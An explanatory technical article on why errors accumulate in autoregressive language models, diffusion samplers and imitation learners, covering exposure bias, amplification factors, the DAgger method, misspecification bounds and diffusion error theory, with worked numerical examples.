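# Why errors compound in iterative generative models, and where those models are least reliable

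## How iterative generators work and how their errors add up

An *iterative generator* is a machine-learning model that builds its output in a chain of steps, each taking the previous step's result as input. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and adds it to the text from which it predicts the next. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it over tens or hundreds of steps. Many video models and learned weather models also work in chains, with each step producing a frame or a few hours of forecast. The *horizon* is the length of the chain, measured in tokens, frames or actions. In the theory of diffusion models, it is the total time for which the noising process runs.

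Building outputs in steps makes learning easier. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* that each step is an ordinary prediction problem for which the data themselves supply the right answers. But a mistake made early becomes an input to later steps. Some mistakes grow until the output is useless, while others fade within a few steps.

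### Predicting the next token

Researchers call a model that predicts each token from the ones before it *autoregressive*. Suppose such a model has to write the sequence 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, in which each number is three more than the last and counts as one token. The probability of the sequence's beginning splits into a product of next-token predictions, where the bar means "given":

p(2, 5, 8, 11) = p(2) · p(5 | 2) · p(8 | 2, 5) · p(11 | 2, 5, 8)

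This split is exact because any distribution over sequences can be factored this way. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each true next token, and generation samples tokens one at a time.

During training, the history to the right of the bar always comes from the data. If the model would have written 12 instead of 11, the next training step still gives it 2, 5, 8, 11 and trains it to predict 14. This is called *teacher forcing*, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits to Williams and Zipser in 1989. When the model generates a sequence, the history includes its own outputs, so after writing 12 it must continue from 2, 5, 8, 12, a sequence that its training data never contained.

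*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called this mismatch *exposure bias*. It is a special case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives in use. Here, the generator itself causes the shift. Exposure bias appears only in a *rollout*, a full run of the chain on the model's own outputs, so a low training loss is no evidence against it.

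A model can sometimes return to a correct course after an error, through later steps, outside feedback or a check. This is called *recovery*. Suppose a model continues the sequence 2, 5, 8 with 12 instead of 11. If it simply adds 3 to the last number, it will go on to 15, 18 and 21, and every number will be one too high. If it also uses the earlier numbers, it can write 14 next and be correct again. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) quantifies recovery for imitation learning, the problem of copying an expert's actions, which includes next-token prediction as a special case. Its measure is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When this is small, the expert can largely recover from any single wrong action.

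Researchers have disagreed about how much exposure bias hurts language models. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had models continue passages of real text and passages of their own, then compared the continuations. Continuations of the models' own text were worse, but the loss was limited and did not seem to build up during generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) used a definition of the bias from imitation learning and found that models trained by teacher forcing do accumulate errors. The two papers measured the bias differently, which may explain part of the conflict. He and colleagues scored continuations for quality, diversity and consistency. Open-ended prose is a lenient test, because a story can still be good with an odd sentence in it, whereas one wrong digit makes a sum incorrect.

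### Removing noise step by step

The simplest useful example of a diffusion model generates single numbers. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues drew training data from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Training adds random noise of some strength to a data point, say 2.03, and teaches a network to predict that noise from the noisy value. At the greatest strength, nothing of the original number remains. Generation starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, over 1,000 steps in this experiment.

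The network in effect learns the *score*, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. For one-dimensional data, this is the slope of the logarithm of the curve showing how common each noisy value is. The score points towards more common values, and the predicted noise is the score with its sign reversed and its scale changed. Following the score moves a random starting point to one of the three clusters.

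Each cluster is a *mode*, a region where data concentrate. In a set of photographs, a mode might be one type of image. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centres, in a *sparse region*, which has few or no training examples. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs it can produce. Bell curves never reach zero, so Aithal and colleagues count an output as outside the support when its true probability density falls below a very small threshold. Diffusion researchers call such an *out-of-support sample* a hallucination, and a familiar example is a hand with six fingers.

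A network can learn inaccurate scores in the gaps between modes, partly because training weights the error at each point by how often data fall there. The network can be badly wrong at a point in a gap, such as 1.5, and barely increase its training loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes inaccurate scores in low-density regions to the scarcity of data there. Strong noise partly fixes the problem by spreading the data across the gaps, so diffusion models train on many noise levels. In the last steps of generation, however, the noise is faint and the gaps are empty again.

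The true score is also hard for a network to learn there, because it jumps. In the three-cluster example without noise, the score is about −200 just to the left of 1.5, which pulls samples towards 1, and about +200 just to the right, which pulls them towards 2. The network of Aithal and colleagues learned a smoothed version of such jumps, and some of its samples ended up between the clusters.

### Measuring the distance from the truth

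*Per-step error* is how far one step's prediction is from the correct one, on a given input. *Chain error* is how far the finished output, or the whole distribution of outputs, is from the correct one. When the comparison is between distributions, the literature mostly uses these measures:

- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1.
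- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over samples from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the other's; it becomes infinite if the other rules out something that the first produces.
- Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities, summing their squared differences, and stays finite even where KL divergence does not.

If a model of a fair coin gives heads 60% of the time, the total variation distance between the coin and the model is 0.1, the KL divergence from coin to model is about 0.020, and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.010. Total variation is the easiest of these to interpret in practice. If a grader scores every output between 0 and 1, the average score for the model's outputs differs from the average for true outputs by at most the total variation distance.

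### Fresh error and inherited error

Training loss measures the error of single steps on true inputs, so it doesn't show how wrong a step is on the input it actually receives during generation, or how much of the earlier error that step passes on.

*On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (Li and van der Schaar, 2023) builds a theory around this separation. Its "modular error" is the error of one denoising step, averaged over the inputs that the model's earlier steps produce. Its "cumulative error" is the gap between the model's distribution and the true one after that step. The cumulative error after a step equals the cumulative error before it multiplied by an *amplification factor*, plus the modular error. The factor measures how much of the error in a step's input carries over to its output. Errors from earlier steps shrink if the factor is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

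Li and van der Schaar used the equation to argue against earlier papers that inferred error growth in diffusion models from their chain structure alone. If the factor were zero at every step, each step would wipe out the error it inherited, and the output would carry only the last step's error, however long the chain. Some older sequence models, such as conditional random fields, which label a sequence as a whole, do not propagate errors. Li and van der Schaar do conclude that the factor is at least 1 for standard diffusion models, but their proof assumes that the network's output follows the same bell curve whatever its input, which is a strong assumption when the inputs are unfamiliar.

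### The recursion in numbers

The simplest version keeps both quantities fixed. Let e(k) be the error after k steps, a the amplification factor and d the fresh error that each step adds:

e(k+1) = a · e(k) + d

Starting from zero, the error after n steps is e(n) = d · (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). With d = 0.01, it develops as follows.

| Amplification factor | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
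|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| a = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| a = 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 26 | about 3,460 |

These chains all have the same structure and add the same new error, d = 0.01, at each step. With a = 0.9 the total error levels off at d/(1 − a) = 0.1, however long the chain runs. With a = 1 the errors add up without shrinking or growing. With a = 1.05 the first step's error of 0.01 has grown to 1.25 by the hundredth step, whereas with a = 0.9 it has almost disappeared. But after ten steps the rows barely differ, so a short test is a poor guide to a long run.

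Better single steps help less than one might expect in an amplifying chain. Halving d cuts the 26 to 13; bringing a down from 1.05 to 1 cuts it to 1. (The 26 makes sense only for a quantity without a ceiling, such as a temperature error in degrees. A total variation distance stops at 1, when the output is wholly wrong.)

In a real generator, neither a nor d is constant. Foster and colleagues describe the usual worry that small early deviations lead a rollout into regions where the model imitates less accurately, so the fresh error rises with the error already present. If it rises by c for every unit of inherited error, the recursion becomes e(k+1) = (a + c) · e(k) + d. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.15, errors grow as if a were 1.05. A sampler that damps errors on familiar inputs can therefore amplify them once it drifts into a region with little training data.

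Zhong, Yan and Zhang (2025), in *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models*, derived a recursion of this form, with a matrix in place of *a*, for a diffusion sampler whose network had been compressed to save computation. On a model that generates small photographs, they found that the matrix's norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an error, was above 1 at all time steps. Errors could therefore grow exponentially, but they need not, because the norm describes only the worst direction, and errors in other directions may shrink.

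The factor also depends on how one runs the model. Yuan, Jeong and Aghazadeh (2026), in *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion*, tested this on a toy diffusion model with 15 possible states. With exact scores, a nearly deterministic sampler reached a low error sooner. When they deliberately corrupted the scores, a sampler with more random jumps ended with less error. They attribute this to random jumps mixing probability between states, which dilutes inherited error but gives more weight to each step's own error. A change that lowers a can therefore raise d.

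### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs cover every system that meets their assumptions, so their usefulness depends on those assumptions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that results for next-token prediction depend heavily on *misspecification*, the case in which no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution. An upper bound that grows with the horizon also doesn't prove that errors grow. Giapitzakis and colleagues note that the standard bound for diffusion compares whole paths from noise to image, although later steps may shrink early errors.

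When researchers define the data distribution themselves, as with the three bell curves, they can measure the score error exactly at any point and count exactly how many outputs are impossible. Photographs and text may behave differently.

Interventions come closest to establishing a cause because they change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Adversarial Error Correction for Visual Autoregressive Generation* (2026) added patches of noise at the fourth scale of a generator that draws from coarse to fine, and the noise persisted and spread through scales five to nine. The paper also presents a theorem that errors must grow, but this is weaker support because the theorem assumes an upper limit on how strongly a step can react to a change in its input, and an upper limit cannot guarantee growth. Researchers can also intervene in training. If training a model on its own outputs improves its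 rollouts, exposure bias was probably making them worse.

Curves of accuracy against length come from the systems people use, but they don't separate new errors from those caused by earlier ones. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, only 37% of 100-step runs will be free of errors, even though no error makes another more likely. A flat curve is more informative. Foster and colleagues trained models to copy experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and varied the number of steps. On a reward scale that did not depend on length, the gap between the models and the experts did not grow with more steps.

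Researchers can measure how fast the per-step error rises once inputs are unfamiliar by testing a model on conditions they kept out of its training data. The results apply only to those conditions, and the tests require knowing what the training data contained, which is hard for a model trained on much of the internet.

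## Mathematical results on models that generate one token at a time

The best-known argument that language models must fail on long outputs is one that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has made in papers, posts and talks, including the seminar reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If each new token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that half of all answers have gone wrong after about 70 tokens if the error rate is 1% per token, and after about 700 if it is 0.1%. Better training lowers e, but this only delays the decline.

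The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. The formula requires that e is the same at every token, that errors at different tokens are independent, and that an answer never recovers once it goes wrong. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The share of correct answers can change a great deal when errors are linked and the risk varies between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and carry no risk of error, while the other half are hard and carry a 2% risk at each token. The average risk is 1% per token, but 57% of 100-token answers are correct, compared with 37% if every token had an independent 1% risk. For 1,000-token answers, the share is about half, compared with almost none. The errors are not independent because they occur only on hard prompts, where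 every other token is also at risk.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a constant error rate in another way. It divides tokens into a few key ones, which depend on distant context, and many easy ones, whose error rate falls as context accumulates. If the number of key tokens stops growing at some length, reliability stops falling too. The paper assembles this model from other groups' findings and does not fit it to data. One of those findings is that key tokens make up about 9% of natural text. If that share is fixed, their number grows in proportion to length, and reliability again declines exponentially, but more slowly. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, about 40% of 1,000-token answers would be correct. Reliability would level off only if key tokens became rarer in longer texts, which is still a hypothesis.

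### What recovery changes

Miranda's alternative to irreversible errors is a chain with two states, on course and off course. At each step, a run on course goes off with probability e, and a run off course returns with probability r. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the share of runs on course settles at 10/11, or about 91%, where departures balance returns. The share off course follows the recursion from the previous section, with an amplification factor of 0.89 and a fresh error of 0.01.

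In this same chain, the probability that all 1,000 steps are correct is 0.99^1000, about 0.00004, but the probability of being on course at a given step, such as the last, is much higher. The first probability applies if one error ruins the whole output, as a false line ruins a proof, and the second applies if only the final result of a calculation matters and the model repairs its errors along the way.

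The next table shows the average number of steps that a run spends off course, with e = 0.01 throughout.

| Chance of recovery per step | In 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps | On course at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 90 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 29 | 476 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 37 | 901 | 0.004% |

If a model cannot recover from an error, every later step is also wrong, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong steps by seventy. With a recovery probability of 0.1, going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies it by only about eleven.

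A checker can let a model recover from errors that it couldn't recover from alone. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, rejects an invalid step, so the model can go back and try another. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to measured success rates at different lengths to see which describes a model working with such a checker.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defends a more general form of exponential decline. An output counts as acceptable if its distance from a reference answer stays within some tolerance, so a paraphrase can be acceptable. Suppose that, while the output is still acceptable, the next token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the tolerance on its own. Then an output of length L is acceptable with probability at most exp(−εL), and smaller errors that use up part of the tolerance lower this further. For ε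 = 0.01 and L = 1,000, the bound is about 0.00005, close to LeCun's figure.

Majumdar's proof assumes that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the reference, so later tokens cannot undo an error. This is true if distance means the number of wrong tokens, because a wrong token stays in the output. It is false for measures that matter more in practice, including the number of failed tests, which Majumdar suggests for program code. A program that wrongly sets a total to 1 and resets it to 0 on the next line passes every test, although it would fail some without the second line. Similarly, a worked solution can contain a mistake, correct it and reach the right answer. The theorem therefore bounds the probability that an output stays within the tolerance at every step, which equals the probability of an acceptable final result only where errors are permanent.

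Majumdar also argues that errors spread less in code than in poetry, because a token of code depends mostly on its neighbours, while rhyme and tone tie a whole poem together. The supporting measurements cover stretches of only 32 tokens, too short to include both a function and a definition it depends on hundreds of lines earlier. A stronger argument is that a program can check the syntax and types of incomplete code, whereas a poem's rhyme scheme can't be judged from its first line. If the program replaces a faulty beginning with a sound one, errors have less time to spread.

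### Quadratic and linear growth in imitation learning

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied a learner that trains on an expert's behaviour and then acts alone. Let H be the horizon and ε the per-step error, defined as the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If each decision stood alone, the expected number of mistakes would be Hε. Ross and Bagnell showed that when the learner cannot recover from a mistake, its extra cost relative to the expert can grow with the square of the horizon, up to H²ε if each step costs between 0 and 1.

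The probability that the learner departs from the expert somewhere in H steps is at most the sum of the per-step errors, Hε. After a departure, the learner may stay in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, losing up to 1 per step, or at most H in total. Multiplying the probability by the total loss gives the bound, H²ε.

*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives an example that reaches this worst case. The expert moves from a starting state to a good state and stays there, earning 1 at each step. The learner takes the wrong action at the start with probability Hε and makes no mistakes in the good state, so its average error on the expert's path is exactly ε. But a wrong first action leads to a bad state that the expert never visited, where the learner keeps choosing wrongly and earns nothing. Its expected loss over H steps is εH(H − 1). With ε = 0.001, that is 9.9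 over 100 steps and 39.8 over 200, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the loss.

Mistakes can multiply even when the learner has the right rule. *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) gives an example in which the learner sees a 0 or a 1 at each step and has to press one of two buttons. After the first step, the right button is 1 if the new digit differs from the previous correct answer, and 0 otherwise. If the learner applies this rule to its own previous answer, one slip makes it press the wrong button at every step until a second slip corrects it. Recovery is then exactly as rare as error, as in the middle row of the table, and with ε = 0.01 the learner makes 29 mistakes on average in 100 steps instead of one. Kääriäinen's 2006 formula for a sequence-prediction problem, quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*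 (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), gives the same number.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the problem in a racing game. A learner trained on screen images and a person's steering failed three or four times per lap. Its error on new images from the person's driving was close to its training error, so it had not simply memorised its examples, and no amount of extra data fixed the problem. Small steering errors took the car towards the edge of the road, where the person rarely drove, so the learner had hardly any examples of steering back. Bagnell adds that the H in these bounds stands for the number of steps over which one mistake can have effects, which may be much smaller than the total number of decisions.

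Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data from the states the learner actually reaches. The learner drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each of those states. The learner then retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. Bagnell reports that in the racing game this brought failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of expert examples. Some training methods for video models build on the same idea.

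Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger works by comparing the expert with a learner whose error is ε on the states it visits itself. They use a series of hybrids, in which the learner takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. Raising t by one changes who makes a single decision. The total loss changes only if the learner and expert disagree on that decision, and then it rises by at most u, the measure of harm from a single wrong action introduced in the previous section. Adding up all H changes gives an extra loss of at most uHε. When the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and this bound grows linearly with the horizon. When a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic again.

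DAgger can find a learner with a small error on its own states. Each round measures the current learner on the states it produces, then chooses as the next learner the one that would have done best on all rounds so far. For a suitable class of losses, the average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single learner in hindsight. If the average is low, at least one of the learners must have a low error on its own states. The proof needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. It also needs some single learner to do well on all the states that came up, and a wider range of states can be too hard to fit. DAgger also requires an expert who can label any state on demand.

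### When training on whole sequences removes the penalty

Language models learn mostly from finished texts, without an expert to consult. Foster and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, learning this way does not make error grow with the length of the text.

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. Researchers have also studied how small the error becomes when a model trains on N demonstrations with the log loss, the usual loss for language models. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each true token, summed over the sequence. This sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence, so training fits the distribution over whole sequences even though the model predicts one token at a time.

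If the true model is one of M candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the trained model and the true one is at most 2·log(M/δ)/N, regardless of output length. For a million candidates, N = 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0034. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that such a bound also limits how much worse the model's outputs can be. In this example, if a grader scores outputs between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most 0.058 below that of true outputs, whether they have 100 tokens or 100,000.

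Foster and colleagues obtain a sharper result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. They consider the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because both produce the same history up to the first disagreement. An error measured on the expert's runs therefore carries over to the learner's own runs without an extra factor. The lost reward is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn.

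Janson's example is consistent with this because it keeps ε fixed while H grows, so the probability of a wrong first action, Hε, also grows. Training with the log loss limits that probability to a multiple of 1/N at any horizon. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the lost reward grows linearly with the horizon. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, as when a grader scores the finished text, the lost reward does not grow with the horizon.

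The same parameters must serve every step, as they do in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of M grows in proportion to H, the penalty returns, and DAgger regains its advantage. Experts who act partly at random, as is the case for text, are also harder to imitate. The guaranteed loss then falls only with the square root of N, and when there is a reward at every step, some problems require a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of H. In small experiments on text generation, Foster and colleagues found that performance was largely independent of the horizon, though the results were more mixed than for their walking and Atari tasks.

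### Growth without exposure bias

The guarantee also requires that the class of models contains the true distribution, and no real model reproduces the distribution of all text on the internet. When the class does not contain the true distribution (misspecification), Rohatgi and colleagues compare the trained model with the best model in the class. They use an approximation factor C, where the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution is at most C times the best model's, plus a term that vanishes with more data.

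For the log loss, C can grow in proportion to H, and it can be infinite if a model may give zero probability to something that does occur. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that a smoothed loss keeps C finite, but they proved that any objective that adds up a separate term for each token must have C of order H on some problems. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator can use the same data to keep C below a constant at any horizon, but it requires an impractical min-max search over the whole class. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of H. That left open whether an efficient method could achieve a smaller power, such as the square root of H.

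Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found such a method in November 2026 (*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*). They also give a small example of how the log loss goes wrong. A model writes H tokens, each 0 or 1, and has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. Most prompts are common, and their correct continuation is a series of fair coin flips. One prompt in H is rare, and its correct continuation is all ones. The model writes a 1 with probability σ(θ/√H) after a common prompt and σ(θ) after a rare one, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability.

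With θ = 0 the model flips fair coins everywhere. It is exactly right after common prompts and wrong after rare ones, so its squared Hellinger distance from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 2, is about 2/H. With θ = 1 the probability of a 1 after a rare prompt rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The log loss is lowest at θ = 1, as the following sums show:

- A rare prompt comes up with probability 1/H, but it brings H tokens, and raising θ to 1 lowers the loss on each by 0.38. The average saving per sequence is 0.38.
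- After a common prompt, each token is now slightly biased, which costs about 1/(8H). Over H tokens this adds up to about 0.125.

At every horizon H, training lowers the loss on rare prompts by more than it raises the loss on common ones, so the model ends up worse on common prompts. After a common prompt, the average number of ones in a sequence rises by √H/4, or half a standard deviation. This makes the squared Hellinger distance about 0.06 however large H is. For H = 10,000, the best model in the class reaches 0.0002, about 300 times less. The model gains nothing useful on rare prompts either, because its probability of writing only ones is 0.73^H, practically zero.

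The problem arises because one parameter has to serve both kinds of prompt, while the log loss counts an error once for every token it affects. Exposure bias plays no part. Each token depends only on the prompt, not on earlier tokens, so the model receives the same inputs in use as in training, and training it on its own outputs would not help. Neither would more data or better optimisation, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data and an exact optimum.

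Jiang and colleagues' algorithm limits the influence of exceptional sequences by giving less weight to training sequences that would change the parameters unusually strongly. To keep the search from stalling, it adds back a fraction τ of the ordinary, unweighted update. Let α be the part of the true distribution that the best model cannot capture, and let H be the horizon. Down-weighting then adds an error of about α/τ, and adding back the ordinary update adds about τHα. The sum is smallest at τ = 1/√H, where both terms equal √H·α. For a horizon of 10,000, this reduces the factor multiplying α from order 10,000 to order 100. If the model has fewer than √H parameters, a different procedure reduces the factor to the number of parameters.

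They also proved that no efficient algorithm that returns a member of the class can do better than the square root when the number of parameters has no limit. The proof assumes that some problems in the class NP have no efficient randomised solution, which most computer scientists believe. Both results concern models that have two possible tokens and learn only the weights on a fixed set of features. A transformer learns its features as well, and an algorithm that may return a model from outside the class might do better. The results also describe worst cases, but they show that chain error can grow with length for a reason unrelated to a model reading its own mistakes.

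### Continuous actions

The guarantees so far depend on the probability that the learner and the expert choose differently. This works for tokens, because a model can reproduce them exactly. But a steering angle is a real number, which a learner almost never matches exactly, so the probability of disagreement is 1 and the bounds no longer limit the error.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, even in stable systems. In these systems, the effect of a small push dies out exponentially fast, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. For a family of such systems, any learner with a smooth, deterministic policy makes an error in use that is exponentially larger in the number of steps, H, than the error achievable on the expert's own states.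 This holds for every training method that uses only the demonstrations.

The proof considers two possible environments, each with its own dynamics and its own expert, and a learner with too little data to tell which one it is in. Each expert's reactions keep its own environment stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert badly. A smooth rule that imitates well must therefore be unstable in one of them, where tiny errors grow exponentially.

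A learner can destabilize a stable system by reacting to a deviation in a way that makes it larger. The deviation would otherwise die out, but these reactions can raise the amplification factor above 1. If the expert never deviated in that direction, the demonstrations contain no examples that would correct the learner's reactions, and the training error stays low.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested a system of this kind, in which the expert always stays at zero in one direction. An ordinary network trained to minimise squared error kept drifting further from the expert. A policy that generates actions with a diffusion model did better, and it improved again when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. The learner does not react to the state during such a block, so the system's own stability can shrink the deviation. Taking random actions or no action gave larger errors at first,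 but those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

If the expert's demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path, plain imitation also avoids exponential error growth. If the system is unstable, demonstrations alone are not enough in the worst case, whatever the algorithm or type of policy. These results concern specially constructed problems, and exponential growth is not the rule for continuous actions. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous actions, yet the gap between learner and expert did not widen with the horizon.

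## Mathematical results on diffusion models

Diffusion models also produce real numbers, but the usual sampler adds random noise at every step. Suppose a perfect step draws the next value from a bell curve centred on 0.500, and the learned step draws it from an equally wide curve centred on 0.501. The curves overlap almost completely, so the total variation distance between them is small and can again be used to bound the error.

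Most of the theory assumes a noising process that, by time t, has multiplied each data point by e^(−t) and added Gaussian noise with variance 1 − e^(−2t). The generator runs this process backwards from time T to time 0 in N steps of size h = T/N. Each step adds h · (x + 2s(x)) to the current value x, where s(x) is the score, and also adds noise with variance 2h.

### Three sources of error

The generator starts from pure noise, although the noised data at time T still contain a faint trace of the original. It holds the score fixed during each step, although the true score keeps changing (the resulting error is the discretization error). And it uses a learned score in place of the true one. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved a bound with one term for each source. Up to a constant factor, the total variation distance between outputs and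 data is at most

√KL · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + Lmh) · √T + ε√T

KL is the divergence of the data from pure noise, d is the number of dimensions, L is a limit on how fast the score changes from point to point, and m is the typical size of a data point. The bound requires the score error, the root-mean-square gap between the learned and true scores, to be at most ε at every noise level.

The starting error shrinks exponentially with T, so T need not be large. Giapitzakis and colleagues take T to be about log(KL/ε). If the data follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in each of two million dimensions, their KL divergence from pure noise is 10^6, and with ε = 0.01 the rule gives T = 18.4.

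T measures how much noise the process adds and removes, and the generator can cover the same T in different numbers of steps. With T = 18.4, it can take 1,000 steps of size 0.0184 or 4,000 steps of size 0.0046. Taking 4,000 steps halves the main part of the discretization error, which is proportional to √h, where h is the step size, but leaves the score term at 4.3ε. In a language model, by contrast, more steps produce a longer text, with more tokens to get right.

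Discretization error therefore depends mostly on computing time. Chen and colleagues' analysis uses a number of steps that grows in proportion to the data's dimension, d, and to the inverse square of the accuracy. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a smaller, intrinsic dimension can replace d when the data fill only a thin part of the space. In *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions*, Gatmiry, Chen and Salim (2026) sought samplers whose number of steps grows only with a power of the logarithm of the required accuracy. These improvements do not reduce the error in the score itself.

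The theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes only that the score error is small on average over the noised data. They consider this assumption realistic because it allows for the large errors that networks make in the gaps between modes. But the resulting guarantee covers only the distribution as a whole. With a total variation distance of 0.04, 4% of outputs could still be impossible under the true distribution.

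### Comparing whole paths

The term ε√T comes from comparing the distributions of entire paths from noise to output. At a point where the learned score is off by δ, a step with the learned score and a step with the exact score draw from Gaussians with the same variance, 2h, and means 2hδ apart, so the KL divergence between them is hδ². KL divergence adds up along a chain, so N steps with a mean squared score error of ε² give a total of Nhε², which equals ε²T. Girsanov's theorem gives the same total in continuous time. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the path distributions is at most √(KL/2), which here is ε√(T/2). Since the output is the last point of the path, the same bound holds for the output distributions.

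The sum averages the score error over the true paths, where training measures it. The proof therefore needs no information about the inputs that the sampler produces for itself, so exposure bias doesn't invalidate the bound. Chen and colleagues point out that an older technique required bounding the score error on those inputs, which is harder.

The path bound can be loose because two sets of paths can differ a great deal and still end in nearly the same place. For example, suppose the data follow a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Noising leaves this distribution unchanged, and the true score is −x. If the learned score is too high by ε everywhere, each step of size h multiplies the inherited shift by 1 − h and adds a new shift of 2hε. This is the recursion e(k+1) = a · e(k) + d with a below 1, so the shift levels off at 2ε. The output's total variation distance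 from the truth is about 0.8ε, however large T is. The path bound is 3.0ε at T = 18.4 and keeps growing with T, because it includes the error added at every step, even error whose effect has decayed by the end.

### The propagation inequality

Li and van der Schaar reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Measuring errors as KL divergences, they prove that

cumulative error after a step ≥ cumulative error before it + the step's own error

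If this held for real models, a diffusion model would never recover from an error. The proof assumes, as mentioned earlier, that the network's output always follows the same standard bell curve. It also requires that the entropy, or spread, of the samples does not increase as the model removes noise. Li and van der Schaar defend the bell-curve assumption by noting that the network learns to predict bell-curve noise and that all noise levels share the same network.

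But the best prediction of the noise is not distributed like the noise. In the one-dimensional example, the ideal network returns its input times √(1 − e^(−2t)). At a low noise level, where e^(−2t) = 0.9, its output has variance 0.1 instead of 1. Inputs that are too high by 1 also raise the predicted noise by 0.32 on average. The assumption rules out this shift, which pulls stray samples back.

The inequality also conflicts with a general fact, used by Chen and colleagues, that an exact denoising step never increases the KL divergence between two distributions passed through it and usually reduces it. In the example, samples that start with a mean of 1 instead of 0 have a mean of 0.37 after one unit of diffusion time, and the divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.07. The inequality implies that it would stay at 0.5 or above. Li and van der Schaar found that the measured error of image models rises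 along the chain, but new errors can cause such a rise even if every step shrinks the error from earlier steps.

### When early errors fade

Giapitzakis and colleagues asked in November 2026 which distributions let the generator forget its early score errors. Their answer uses the Poincaré inequality, a condition on the shape of the data distribution. It holds with constant C if, for every smooth quantity f that one can compute from a data point,

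variance of f ≤ C · average of (slope of f)²

In words, a quantity can't vary much across the data unless it changes noticeably where data lie. For a bell curve, C is the largest variance in any direction. For two modes with an empty gap between them, C is very large, because a function that is 0 on one mode, 1 on the other, and changes only in the gap has a large variance but zero slope almost everywhere that data fall. C also bounds how long a random walk that follows the data's density takes to spread through the distribution. The walk crosses a single bell curve quickly but may take an extremely long time to cross an empty gap.

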